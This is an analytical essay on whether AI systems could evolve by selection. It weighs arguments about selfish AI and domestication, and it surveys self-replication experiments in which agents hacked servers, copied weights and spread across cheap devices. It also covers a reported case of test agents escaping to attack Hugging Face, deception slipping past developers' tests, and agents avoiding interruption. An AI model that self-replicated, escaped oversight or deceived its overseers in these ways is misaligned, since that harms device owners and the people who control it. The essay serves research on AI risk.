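Human culture has had all three departures for thousands of years. People pass on what they learn, borrow from strangers and think before they change a tool. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to accelerate change as culture had. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured culture's acceleration by comparing 573 rates of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and clay pipes with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies.

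Rates of evolution are usually measured in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a million years. Rates look higher over short periods because many changes reverse or stop over long ones, so Perreault compared culture and biology over equal periods. Over one year, technologies typically changed at 21,989 darwins and animals at 14,707, a ratio of 1.5. Over 1,000 years, the rates were 348.5 and 60.85, a ratio of 5.7, which means that a typical measurement changed by 42% in technologies and 6% in animals.

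These ratios are much smaller than humanity's progress from language to the moon landing might suggest. Perreault measured only changes in size, such as the length of a blade, which leaves out far bigger changes, such as replacing swords with rifles. But traditions can also be very stable, and Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. People often copy what others do and punish those who depart from custom, so a population may not adopt improvements even when people can design them.

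Perreault found that culture also changed faster per generation, assuming a human generation of 20 years. That seems to support reading (b), but an idea can pass through many people in 20 years. He acknowledges that nobody knows how long a cultural generation is, so the measurement can't separate the effect of design from that of more frequent copying.

Culture can also change the conditions of its own evolution. *Game-Changing Innovations* presents a mathematical model in which some innovations alter the parameters that govern later cultural change. The model can produce sudden, large shifts without any biological change, though it produces gradual change under other parameters. According to the paper, gaps in the archaeological record can also make steady change look sudden. Lo and Zhao, by contrast, kept such parameters fixed. If self-improving agents could raise their own λ or ρ, they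 would be doing something culture may have done before.

### Would this be a major evolutionary transition?

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that life has gone through eight major transitions, including the origins of chromosomes, complex cells and human language. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains their two main criteria. A major transition changes how life stores and transmits information, and after it, things that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The ancestors of complex cells, for example, were separate microbes. Critics objected that the list lacked unity, because language met the information criterion but did not merge people into a larger organism.

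Szathmáry is also one of the three researchers who now warn that evolvable AI could bring a new major transition. They see similarities to such transitions in the growing scale and complexity of AI systems, new ways of training them, and teams of agents that make it unclear what counts as a single AI. Open Forum replies that ordinary evolution also produces such trends on a smaller scale, so they are not yet evidence of a transition. It accepts that AI could still cause one, for instance by creating a new realm of intelligent life.

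The information criterion gives the strongest case for AI. A person needs years to teach someone else a skill, while copying a model's weights copies its skills exactly. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* emphasises that changes in the basis of inheritance matter because they alter what can evolve afterwards. Selection may have favoured chromosomes for mundane reasons, such as keeping useful genes together, but they later made networks of interacting genes possible. Inherited learning could similarly open up new possibilities. But printing also changed how people store and transmit information, so on this criterion alone AI might be one more step in cultural evolution.

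AI does much worse on the other criterion. Anyone can copy one agent in a team without the rest, and people and AI models don't depend on each other to reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers it essential that the parts merge so that they reproduce together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he distinguished changes in how information is stored from transitions that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection.

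Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that today's language models don't reproduce in the Darwinian sense. They persist while developers retrain and update them, so they keep acquired improvements, as in Lamarckian evolution, but show "persistence without descent". If he is right, their improvement is not a faster version of natural selection, which is what reading (b) claims. His description fits a company's main model, which changes from one release to the next. It fits the Darwin Gödel Machine less well, because that system's archive is a family tree of parents and offspring. His description also leaves out models whose weights anyone can download and modify.

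Rainey describes three ways in which people and AI might become a single evolutionary individual. AI systems that don't reproduce could come to control the conditions in which people live and have children. AI systems that do reproduce could form a partnership with people, as microbes once did inside the first complex cells. Or children could inherit AI as a normal part of their development. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls such a merger speculative.

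A lineage that arises inside another doesn't have to become its partner. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer, in which cells from one animal escape the body's controls and spread to other animals, as has happened in dogs and Tasmanian devils. These cells reproduce, vary and evolve as a separate population at the expense of their hosts. An AI lineage that escaped its makers' control could do the same without becoming part of a larger individual, however quickly it copied itself. People and AI systems that could reproduce only together would meet Rainey's standard for a larger individual, even if they reproduced only once in a human generation.

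## Who does the selecting, and does fast selection breed selfish systems?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents designed their own changes, but people chose the tests that determined which agents left descendants. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this kind of control until selection favours AI systems that spread at people's expense. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection under human control can just as well produce obedient systems, as it did with dogs.

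### Competition and selfishness

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He bases the first premise on competition among companies and among countries. Because agents cost less than employees, firms give them more and more work and stop checking an agent once it has gone months without needing correction. In his example, a company first describes the advertisements it wants in detail. Later it tells the agent to base a new campaign on past successes, and it may eventually let the agent use bank accounts and hire staff. Companies that hold back lose to their competitors. This process meets Lewontin's conditions even though people approve every step.

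Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could have beaten Deep Blue easily, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then picked up abilities their developers had not expected.

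Hendrycks supports the second premise with the example of lions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would not last long. Lions don't need bad intentions to behave this way. In the same sense, Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" when its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so he expects the first agent to do better and leave more copies.

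This definition is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later version of the argument, adds the example of AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. By that standard, selection clearly favours selfish AI, because customers pay for automation. But Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", and this claim about motives doesn't follow from behaviour that is selfish only in its effects.

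Cooperation also evolves in nature, and Hendrycks considers whether it could protect people. Animals often help others that can return the favour, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from such an exchange. More intelligent AIs might also become more moral, though he doesn't want to rely on that. An AI trying to maximise pleasure might decide that people take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs.

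Hendrycks suggests that once AIs develop their own successors, they could modify their code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and those least constrained by their programmers would change the most. Fast copying leaves people less time to notice and reverse a shift towards selfishness, but it isn't why selection favours selfishness in this argument. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* treats selfish AI as the default outcome, though Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented worldwide coordination could prevent it.

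### Breeding is selection too

Boudry and Friederich's paper, *The Selfish Machine*, accepts that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but objects that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets the minimal conditions, which dog breeding also meets, and then predicts selfishness, which is typical of selection that no one directs. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve. For example, owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient.

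Boudry and Friederich compare AI with evolution in the wild using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". Each dimension is a feature that evolving populations have to different degrees, such as accurate copying or success that depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Typical Darwinian populations also change mostly in small steps, and their members inherit from only a few parents. AI is far from typical, since developers can redesign a system from scratch and borrow parts from competitors. Above all, people can foresee some of the effects of a change and choose which versions to keep.

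Godfrey-Smith's framework explains why AI and wild animals might evolve differently, but we can't use it to predict how selfish AI will become. For that, Boudry and Friederich rely on the comparison with domestication. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated so far, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because an army could breed it to kill, just as some people bred dogs to fight.

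Helping something to reproduce is not the same as choosing what reproduces. *Real-World Robot Evolution* separates the two, because evolving robots still need people to assemble them even when people don't select them. The same division works for software and ideas:

| | People choose what to keep | Nobody sets the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People make the copies | A company tests several models and releases the best | People keep humming a tune they can't get out of their heads |
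| Copying needs no human help | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |

The word "domestication" can hide cases like the tune, where people do all the copying but the tune spreads whether or not they like it. AI could spread in a similar way if people kept installing systems without thinking about what they were selecting. *Darwin's LLMs* makes the related argument that evolution acts on whatever patterns of weights get a model copied, even if people do the copying. Boudry and Friederich allow that one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating people into breeding cute dogs, but they find this unnecessary because the breeders' taste already explains the floppy ears. Their answer is convincing for traits that people choose knowingly, but less so for traits that nobody notices.

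In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) questions whether intelligent systems will have selfish drives at all. Every intelligence we have known arose through biological evolution, and he thinks this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence. An animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so selection favoured a drive to stay alive. Training adjusts a language model to give better answers, so it favours wanting to stay switched on only if that improves the answers. This argument is less reassuring for agents that work on one task for a week, because an agent that avoids interruption may finish more often and score higher.

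AI systems might one day take over their own breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that this still wouldn't be blind evolution, because a superintelligent AI would plan its own improvements. That is a good reply to the claim that natural selection will take over, but people would still have lost control of the process.

### Do markets reward safety?

Hendrycks expects competition to reward agents with weak rules. Boudry and Friederich counter that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Regulators set standards, investigators studied crashes, and airlines with poor safety records lost customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to weaken its standards.

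Both arguments can hold, depending on the size of the fines. Suppose a company earns $1,000 each time its agent breaks a rule, and regulators catch one violation in 20. If the fine is $10,000, the company still gains an average of $500 per violation and has a reason to make more copies of the agent. If the fine is $50,000, the company loses an average of $1,500 per violation, and the same competition favours agents that obey the rule. Hendrycks allows for this in his own example, where rule-breaking pays as long as "the fines do not exceed the profits".

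AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear plants, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Nuclear inspectors can look for known failures, such as a loss of coolant, while general-purpose AI could do harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than the inside of a large model. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason for either problem to favour selfishness, since developers would still select for what customers and regulators want. They are right that poor understanding doesn't make selection blind, but developers can only select against harms that somebody detects. An airline crash is hard to hide, whereas a customer may never find out that an agent gave bad financial advice to earn a commission.

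### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry addressed the question in *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. Boudry answered in May with an essay, which Quillette also published. In July, PNAS printed his shorter letter and the three researchers' reply.

#### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues don't find domestication a reassuring comparison. People bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control, such as the taste of a cow's milk, while developers breed AI for cognitive ability. They warn that this could close "the very gap that enables human control", in a passage Boudry quotes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selection for intelligence should make AI better at deceiving people and escaping.

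Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that these programs now far outplay people without having become harder to control. This shows that ability needn't bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program only chooses moves. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe its goals as narrow and note that it has no idea what it is or how it affects the world. An agent that can write code and use a bank account has many more ways to escape control, whether or not it wants to dominate anyone.

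Selecting for one trait can change another, which animal breeders call a correlated response. Suppose that variants of an agent that complete 10 percentage points more of their tasks also obey a command to stop 2 points less often, and that copies inherit both tendencies. If a developer selects only for completed tasks and gains 3 points per generation, then after ten generations the agents will complete 30 points more of their tasks, but their obedience will have fallen by 6 points, say from 99% to 93%. With four-hour generations, this would take 40 hours.

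If more capable agents were also more obedient, selecting for capability would make them safer. A developer can also test for both traits and keep only agents that do well on each, though this may slow progress on tasks. Müller and colleagues expect a trade-off between usefulness and control, but nobody has measured how strong it is across AI lineages, or whether some lineages show the opposite relationship. Their objection is better stated as a claim about this trade-off than as a general claim about intelligence, because developers could test it on the agents they breed.

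#### Thousands of breeders

Anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights, so no single developer decides what its descendants are like. The April paper argues that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for obedience, a platform might later favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals might favour those that get past filters.

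Boudry points out that domestication never had central control either. Thousands of farmers developed medieval crops, often without meaning to. He thinks having a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will end up selfish, just as different breeders took dogs in different directions. He also counts criminals who select AI for attacks as breeders. He attributes the resulting harm to their intentions, like the harm from cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

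Having many people choose among AI versions doesn't make selection blind, but their choices can have a common effect that none of them intended. One user might want a tutor and another a programmer, yet both might keep whichever version is harder to remove. Suppose this gives such versions a 1% advantage per generation everywhere. A version that starts as one copy in a million would then need about 1,850 generations to make up 99% of the population. If people chose a new version every month, that would take about 154 years, which would give them plenty of time to object. With four-hour generations, it would take about ten months.

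Darwin called this intermediate case "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. He distinguished it from deliberate breeding. Open-weight models could undergo both kinds of selection at once, since a user may deliberately choose a model for its coding skills and unconsciously favour it for being hard to remove.

#### What behaviour can't reveal

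Müller and colleagues think even controlled breeding can go wrong, partly because tests can miss rare failures. Breeders have always had to judge by what they could see. Boudry and Friederich note that before anyone knew about genes, farmers sometimes bred a potato that turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. They take this as evidence that people can breed what they don't understand. It also supports Müller and colleagues' view, since the farmers controlled reproduction and still got poisonous potatoes.

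Fast copying makes rare failures matter more. A developer has to run about 30,000 test tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. If the developer misses it and starts a million copies, each doing 100 tasks a day, the failure will occur about 10,000 times a day. A breeder who misses a fault in one potato plant usually has at least a growing season before many plants share it.

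#### Has deception evolved?

Müller and colleagues also say that deception makes it harder for people to select safe systems. Boudry doubts that current models are deceptive in the relevant sense, because they learned from human writing and so produce text that fits the situation. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier's observation that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that deception in biology serves the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. A moth with false eyes on its wings intends nothing, but its genes become more common if the trick works. He argues that a deployed language model has no comparable stake in the outcome.

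The comparison is less clear-cut across several versions of a model. If users prefer flattering answers and a developer trains the next version on their ratings, flattery can spread because it earns higher ratings. Hendrycks describes this risk, noting that people can only reward answers they believe to be true. Boudry thinks most examples of deception in models have nothing to do with selection, and he may be right. To show that deception had evolved, one would have to trace it through several generations and find that the more deceptive variants left more copies because they were deceptive.

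Müller and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether deception evolved or arose in training, because either kind gives a system leverage over people. That is a fair answer about danger, but in making it they give up the claim that the deception we see is already a product of evolution. Selection can act on a trait whatever its origin, so deception learned from novels could still spread later.

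Boudry expects selection to work against deception, because companies retrain models that deceive people. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has produced better alignment tools and newer models do better on alignment tests. If deceptive agents left 5% more copies than honest ones when nobody caught them, developers would need to catch and delete only about one in 21 deceptive agents per generation to cancel that advantage. Catching half would quickly eliminate deception that is easy to detect.

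But suppose another variant deceives people more subtly, and developers catch only one in 100. It still leaves about 4% more copies than honest agents and would grow from one in a million to 99% of the population in about 475 generations. Alignment scores might keep rising throughout, because the obvious deceivers would be gone. Ofria's test for fast copiers in Avida had the same kind of blind spot. Boudry and Friederich argue that deception could evolve this way only if it built up over many generations without an effective response from developers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. A test that misses subtle deception would be such a reason, but only if developers kept relying on it.

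#### Where they agree

Both sides regard evolution without human control as dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating agents in the wild and thinks some will probably get loose, by accident or through malice. According to Open Forum, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control lowers the risk. They do not go as far as Hendrycks, who holds that market competition already amounts to Darwinian evolution.

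The two sides still disagree about how close AI is to escaping that control. Müller and colleagues wrote of a possible "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first identified. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of evolution in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew before the pandemic how such diseases could emerge, and could have regulated the risks more strictly. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, as evidence that the change from breeding to an ecosystem is possible. Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds for that change, which would make the disagreement more definite.

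### What speed does for the breeder

The people who control AI systems can also use fast copying. A farmer who develops better wheat has to grow enough seed and wait for other farmers to plant it, but a company that runs its own model can load a new version onto all its machines. A variant that would have needed 370 generations to spread by natural selection then reaches every user in one update. Loading the new weights takes minutes, although companies often update a few machines first in case something goes wrong.

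If each new copy in such an update counts as the only descendant of the one it replaced, all the old copies have the same fitness. The selection term in Price's equation is then zero, and the whole change is in the transmission term. No copy had to outcompete another in use, because the developer had already selected among test versions. Organisms have nothing quite like this, which gives reading (b) some support even when people remain fully in charge.

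In Hendrycks's example, web browsers get small fixes weekly but larger changes year by year. Companies likewise release new AI models every few months, even though they could install one in minutes, because most of the time goes into building and testing the next version.

An update reaches only copies that the developer controls. It can't replace open weights that people have already downloaded, and a feral system would have no reason to install it. Updating every copy at once also gives them all any new flaw. Farmers plant several varieties so that one disease won't destroy the whole field, and a developer can get similar protection by keeping some older versions running.

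### Human checking doesn't get faster

Hendrycks imagines AI systems that make thousands of changes an hour without supervision. If a person needed ten minutes to review a change, 1,000 changes an hour would keep 167 people busy around the clock. With twice as many computers, the systems can make twice as many changes, but the developer then needs twice as many reviewers.

The time between inspections matters even if no one tries to review every change. Suppose a deceptive variant has a 5% advantage and starts as one copy in 10,000, and a developer inspects the population once a month. With monthly generations, the variant will still be about one in 10,000 at the next inspection. With four-hour generations, it will make up about 39% of the population after 180 generations. Selection is equally strong per generation in both cases, which fits reading (a), but people get far fewer chances to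 intervene with four-hour generations, as reading (c) requires.

Developers can run automatic tests in every generation and ask people to examine only the suspicious cases. This works for faults that a program can recognise, but variants can adapt to a test, and they have more opportunity to do so the more generations pass before someone changes it. Once people find a problem in a hosted model, they can remove every copy within minutes, but finding it may take weeks.

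### When a million copies count as one

Copies of the same model may compete as a group rather than as individuals. The researcher Carl Shulman discussed this in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a paper about software that imitates human brains closely enough to do human work. He argued that selection could favour groups of related copies, which he called superorganisms, whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A copy that didn't mind being deleted after finishing a job would help its group by freeing the machine to run another copy.

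Biologists explain similar sacrifices in animals with Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

Here *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is their relatedness. Human siblings have an *r* of one half, so selection favours a sacrifice for a sibling only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Identical copies have an *r* of one, so selection can favour any sacrifice whose benefit to the other copies exceeds its cost. Hendrycks states the inequality incorrectly, but the correct version supports his conclusion that kin selection would make AIs favour one another over people, who share no lineage with them.

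The members of Shulman's groups would therefore show little selfishness towards one another, but each group could still be selfish towards everyone else, just as a worker ant's devotion to its colony doesn't make it less dangerous to other insects.

Selection between such groups could also be much slower than copying within them. If 30 companies each run a million identical copies, selection acts on only 30 variants, and only as customers move from one company to another. A company could start new copies in seconds, while competition between companies could take months or years.

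If copies accumulate different memories and pass them on, variants within a group can compete, and one that takes more than its share of computing time may spread even if the group suffers, much as a cancer does in a body. The company can prevent this by regularly restarting every copy from the same saved original. But that also erases what the copies have learned, and customers will usually prefer an agent that remembers them.

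## Can today's AI systems copy themselves without human help?

Müller and colleagues argued that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. To copy itself, a system must obtain a model's weights, find a machine that can run them, start a working copy there, and keep that copy running and paid for. Researchers can make any of these steps easier, for example by supplying the machine or leaving it unlocked, and they did so for at least one step in the main experiments.

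### The Fudan claim

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), noted that OpenAI and Google reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their leading models. The Fudan systems used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, both of which anyone could download. Freiberger, in *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*, puts the systems' success rates at 50% to 90%.

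*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the task rather trivial. The model had to copy itself to another file system in roughly 30 steps, mostly by writing code and typing commands, which language models do well. The researchers ran few trials, and the review found it unclear how often the copies went on to copy themselves. The systems also fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

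The viruses that Farmer and Belin described were already copying themselves in the 1980s, but they followed a fixed procedure, whereas the Fudan systems changed their approach when something went wrong. The experiment was good evidence that the systems could adapt in this way. It was weak evidence about the other steps, because the systems already had their weights and a machine to run them.

### Testing each step separately

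UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, released a more detailed set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected computer, deploying them on other machines and remaining on those machines. The tests ran in a sealed environment that simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible.

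The institute tested five leading models. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would keep working. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication yet.

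The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of the 20 on their hardest versions. These scores are more generous than they look, because a task counted as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This score passes 50% once p reaches 6.7%, so a model could score over 50% on a task it fails more than nine times in ten. That success rate may be good enough for a system that can keep trying, though each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice.

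The institute later reported that success rates on self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests were run in controlled settings, and the institute warned against assuming that models would do as well under real conditions. Outsiders have had little to compare these results with. By spring 2026, TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page, which tracks public scores, had gone 13 months without a new score.

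### Getting onto someone else's machine

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the American organisation Palisade Research, describes a test in which an agent had to break into a server, transfer a model's weights, install the software that runs them, and check that the new copy answered requests. The researchers gave the agent one instruction, switched off the setting that asks a person to approve each command, and left it alone. In some runs, the copy then attacked the next server in a chain.

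According to The Slop News' *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in installing one of Alibaba's Qwen models in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. The researchers didn't have these two models copy themselves because their makers don't publish the weights. The Qwen models did have to copy themselves, and Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts. The Qwen result matters more here than Opus's higher score because it shows how often a model reproduced itself.

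The researchers had put security flaws in the servers and told the models to replicate, so the test doesn't show whether a model would try this unprompted or succeed against a well-defended company. Experts also told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look suspicious. This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for one with 27 billion parameters, which takes up 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

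In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports results from another study, of an AI worm, which is a program that spreads from one computer to the next without anyone's help. The agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, for an overall success rate of about 37%. Clark notes that copying had the highest success rate partly because the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for it. If these rates held everywhere, an agent would have to try almost three machines for each working copy it left. Breaking in was the hardest step, so faster copying would have helped the agent little.

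An agent might be able to copy itself without copying any model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a framework for agents that act over long periods. Such an agent is defined by about 50 kilobytes of text, one twenty-millionth the size of a one-terabyte model. The agent could copy this text and connect the copy to a model that a company already runs. It would then need access to an account instead of a powerful machine, and someone would have to pay the bill.

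### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

An AI system could also avoid the bill by running on household devices, because their owners pay for the electricity. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported Anthropic's tests of whether AI could spread among such devices. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being capable enough. They based this on several separate tests, and no small model did the whole job in any of them.

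One test checked whether a model could start a copy on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, had to get a model running on nine types of machine and succeeded on eight. The machines included Macs, Nvidia's small Jetson Nano computers and one of Google's own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. This flexibility is the main thing a language model adds to an ordinary virus, which usually works only on the systems its author had in mind.

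The researchers also tested whether very cheap hardware could run a useful model. They bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet, for about $55 each. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the boxes had between one and four gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to spread Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters, over all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about one word every three or four seconds. From the speeds they measured on the boxes, the researchers estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma 4 would take 71 to 150 hours.

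Only one test covered spread from device to device. The researchers set up eight simulated Android devices and started an agent that had to reach the others, transfer files and get a model running on each. The agent, which used the 744-billion-parameter open-weight model GLM-5.2, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. The smaller models had a way to ask a larger model for help but couldn't use it well.

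The devices required no password or other authentication, so the researchers treat the result as an upper limit. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes their summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". RTTNews notes in *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) that the tests also did not show AI replicating through commercial data centres.

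GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either. It was far too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a ninetieth of its size. The agent spread, but GLM-5.2 directed the copying from that server. If someone had switched the server off, the agents would have lost access to GLM-5.2.

### How close is a working replicator?

Zhou and Freeman expect models with up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They base this projection on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. A small model might reach the required score and still fail at this task, because small models can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

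Palisade's results suggest that the gap may be smaller. In its tests, a 27-billion-parameter model completed the whole sequence in a third of attempts, whereas Anthropic found no model of that size that could. This may be because Palisade's servers could run the model that was attacking them, while Anthropic's devices had room only for much weaker models. So a small model that can already spread between servers might not be able to spread between TV boxes.

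In a much easier test at home, Saxton put a language model with one billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls some of his lights, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. His model was far smaller than any of Anthropic's, but the result is a fair illustration of why small models struggle with tasks that take many steps.

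Other critics questioned whether such a replicator would matter even if it worked. Tom's Hardware points out that an ordinary worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Bonifacic (2026) called the threat "less novel than it seems" in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*. Some experts in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, while others took the warning as a hypothetical rather than a prediction.

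Anthropic's own figures support the view that a network of hijacked devices would provide modest computing power. One such network, Kimwolf, included more than two million devices at its peak. A network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, using 15 devices for each copy, but its total capacity would equal only about 40 H100 chips, little more than the 32 needed to run one copy of Kimi K3.

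Tom's Hardware also calculates that taking over two million devices would require about 6,300 years of an agent's work, even at 28 hours per device, but the copies would share that work. Going from one copy of Gemma 4 to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or seven to fifteen weeks if each doubling takes 71 to 150 hours. This assumes that no attempt fails, no owner unplugs a device and unprotected devices are always easy to find, so a real network would grow more slowly, though it would still take months rather than thousands of years.

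Zhou and Freeman think a future swarm of replicators would more realistically combine different models and hardware than rely on one model or one kind of device. They predict "a future awash with agents", some of them outside human control, but say that this goes beyond their experiments.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks went outside the limits of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

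The agents cooperated on a far larger scale than any replication experiment has reached, but this doesn't show that they evolved. Their behaviour varied (about 500 stayed out of the attack), but there is no evidence that inherited differences affected how many copies each agent left.

The messages may be a better place to look for evolution. *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, in Digital Trends, compares them to notes that a parent model leaves for its successors. An agent that reads a useful message can pass on an altered version, as people do with prompts. To show that the messages evolved, someone would have to trace which ones agents reused and altered, and check whether the more useful versions spread further.

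### From copying to evolving

The table compares the experiments and the incident on Lewontin's conditions for evolution, and on whether copying continued over several generations.

| | Repeated generations | Inherited differences | Effect on number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chain of servers | A few | No, the weights were the same | Not tested |
| Anthropic's eight devices | Eight devices at most | No, each got the same small model | Not tested |
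| Anthropic's inherited notes | Five | Yes, in the notes | Not tested |
| Hugging Face incident | No evidence | Shared messages | No evidence |

#### Repeated generations

At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, a lineage in which each copy got only one attempt would have about one chance in 250 of lasting five generations. If each copy could try ten machines, it would leave 3.3 successors on average, and the population would grow until it ran short of machines. The number of attempts a copy gets before someone removes it matters as much as its success rate, and no test on an isolated network can measure how many it would get.

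#### Inherited differences

Anthropic's most interesting result for evolution is a case of Lamarckian inheritance, in which instances of Qwen3.5-9B left notes on how to set up a model and the next generation read them before trying. Over five generations, the success rate rose from 45% to 84%, according to Digital Trends, while Centrum.cz gives the improved rate as 61% to 84%.

If the improvement in these figures was spread evenly over four or five handovers, each handover removed between 7% and 27% of the remaining failures. Lo and Zhao's example, in which each generation closes a fifth of the gap to the best behaviour, is within that range. The comparison is loose because their model is about a simple choice between two actions, but it makes their assumption about learning seem more plausible.

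Inheritance can also work through training. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) studied generations of models that researchers bred by training them on their parents' output or by merging their parents' weights. A simple learner trained on its parent's output behaved exactly like the Wright–Fisher model, biologists' standard description of how traits spread or vanish by chance. Adding verified real data in each generation counteracted the loss of traits, as immigrants do in a small population. The benefit depended on the number of real examples, not their share of the total. A lineage that passes on notes might benefit similarly from testing them on real devices, because bad advice would fail there.

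#### Differences in who gets copied

The notes improved through learning, without rival sets of notes having to compete. This kind of improvement belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation. To find out whether selection would add to the improvement, researchers would have to let lineages with different notes compete for the same devices and count the copies each lineage left.

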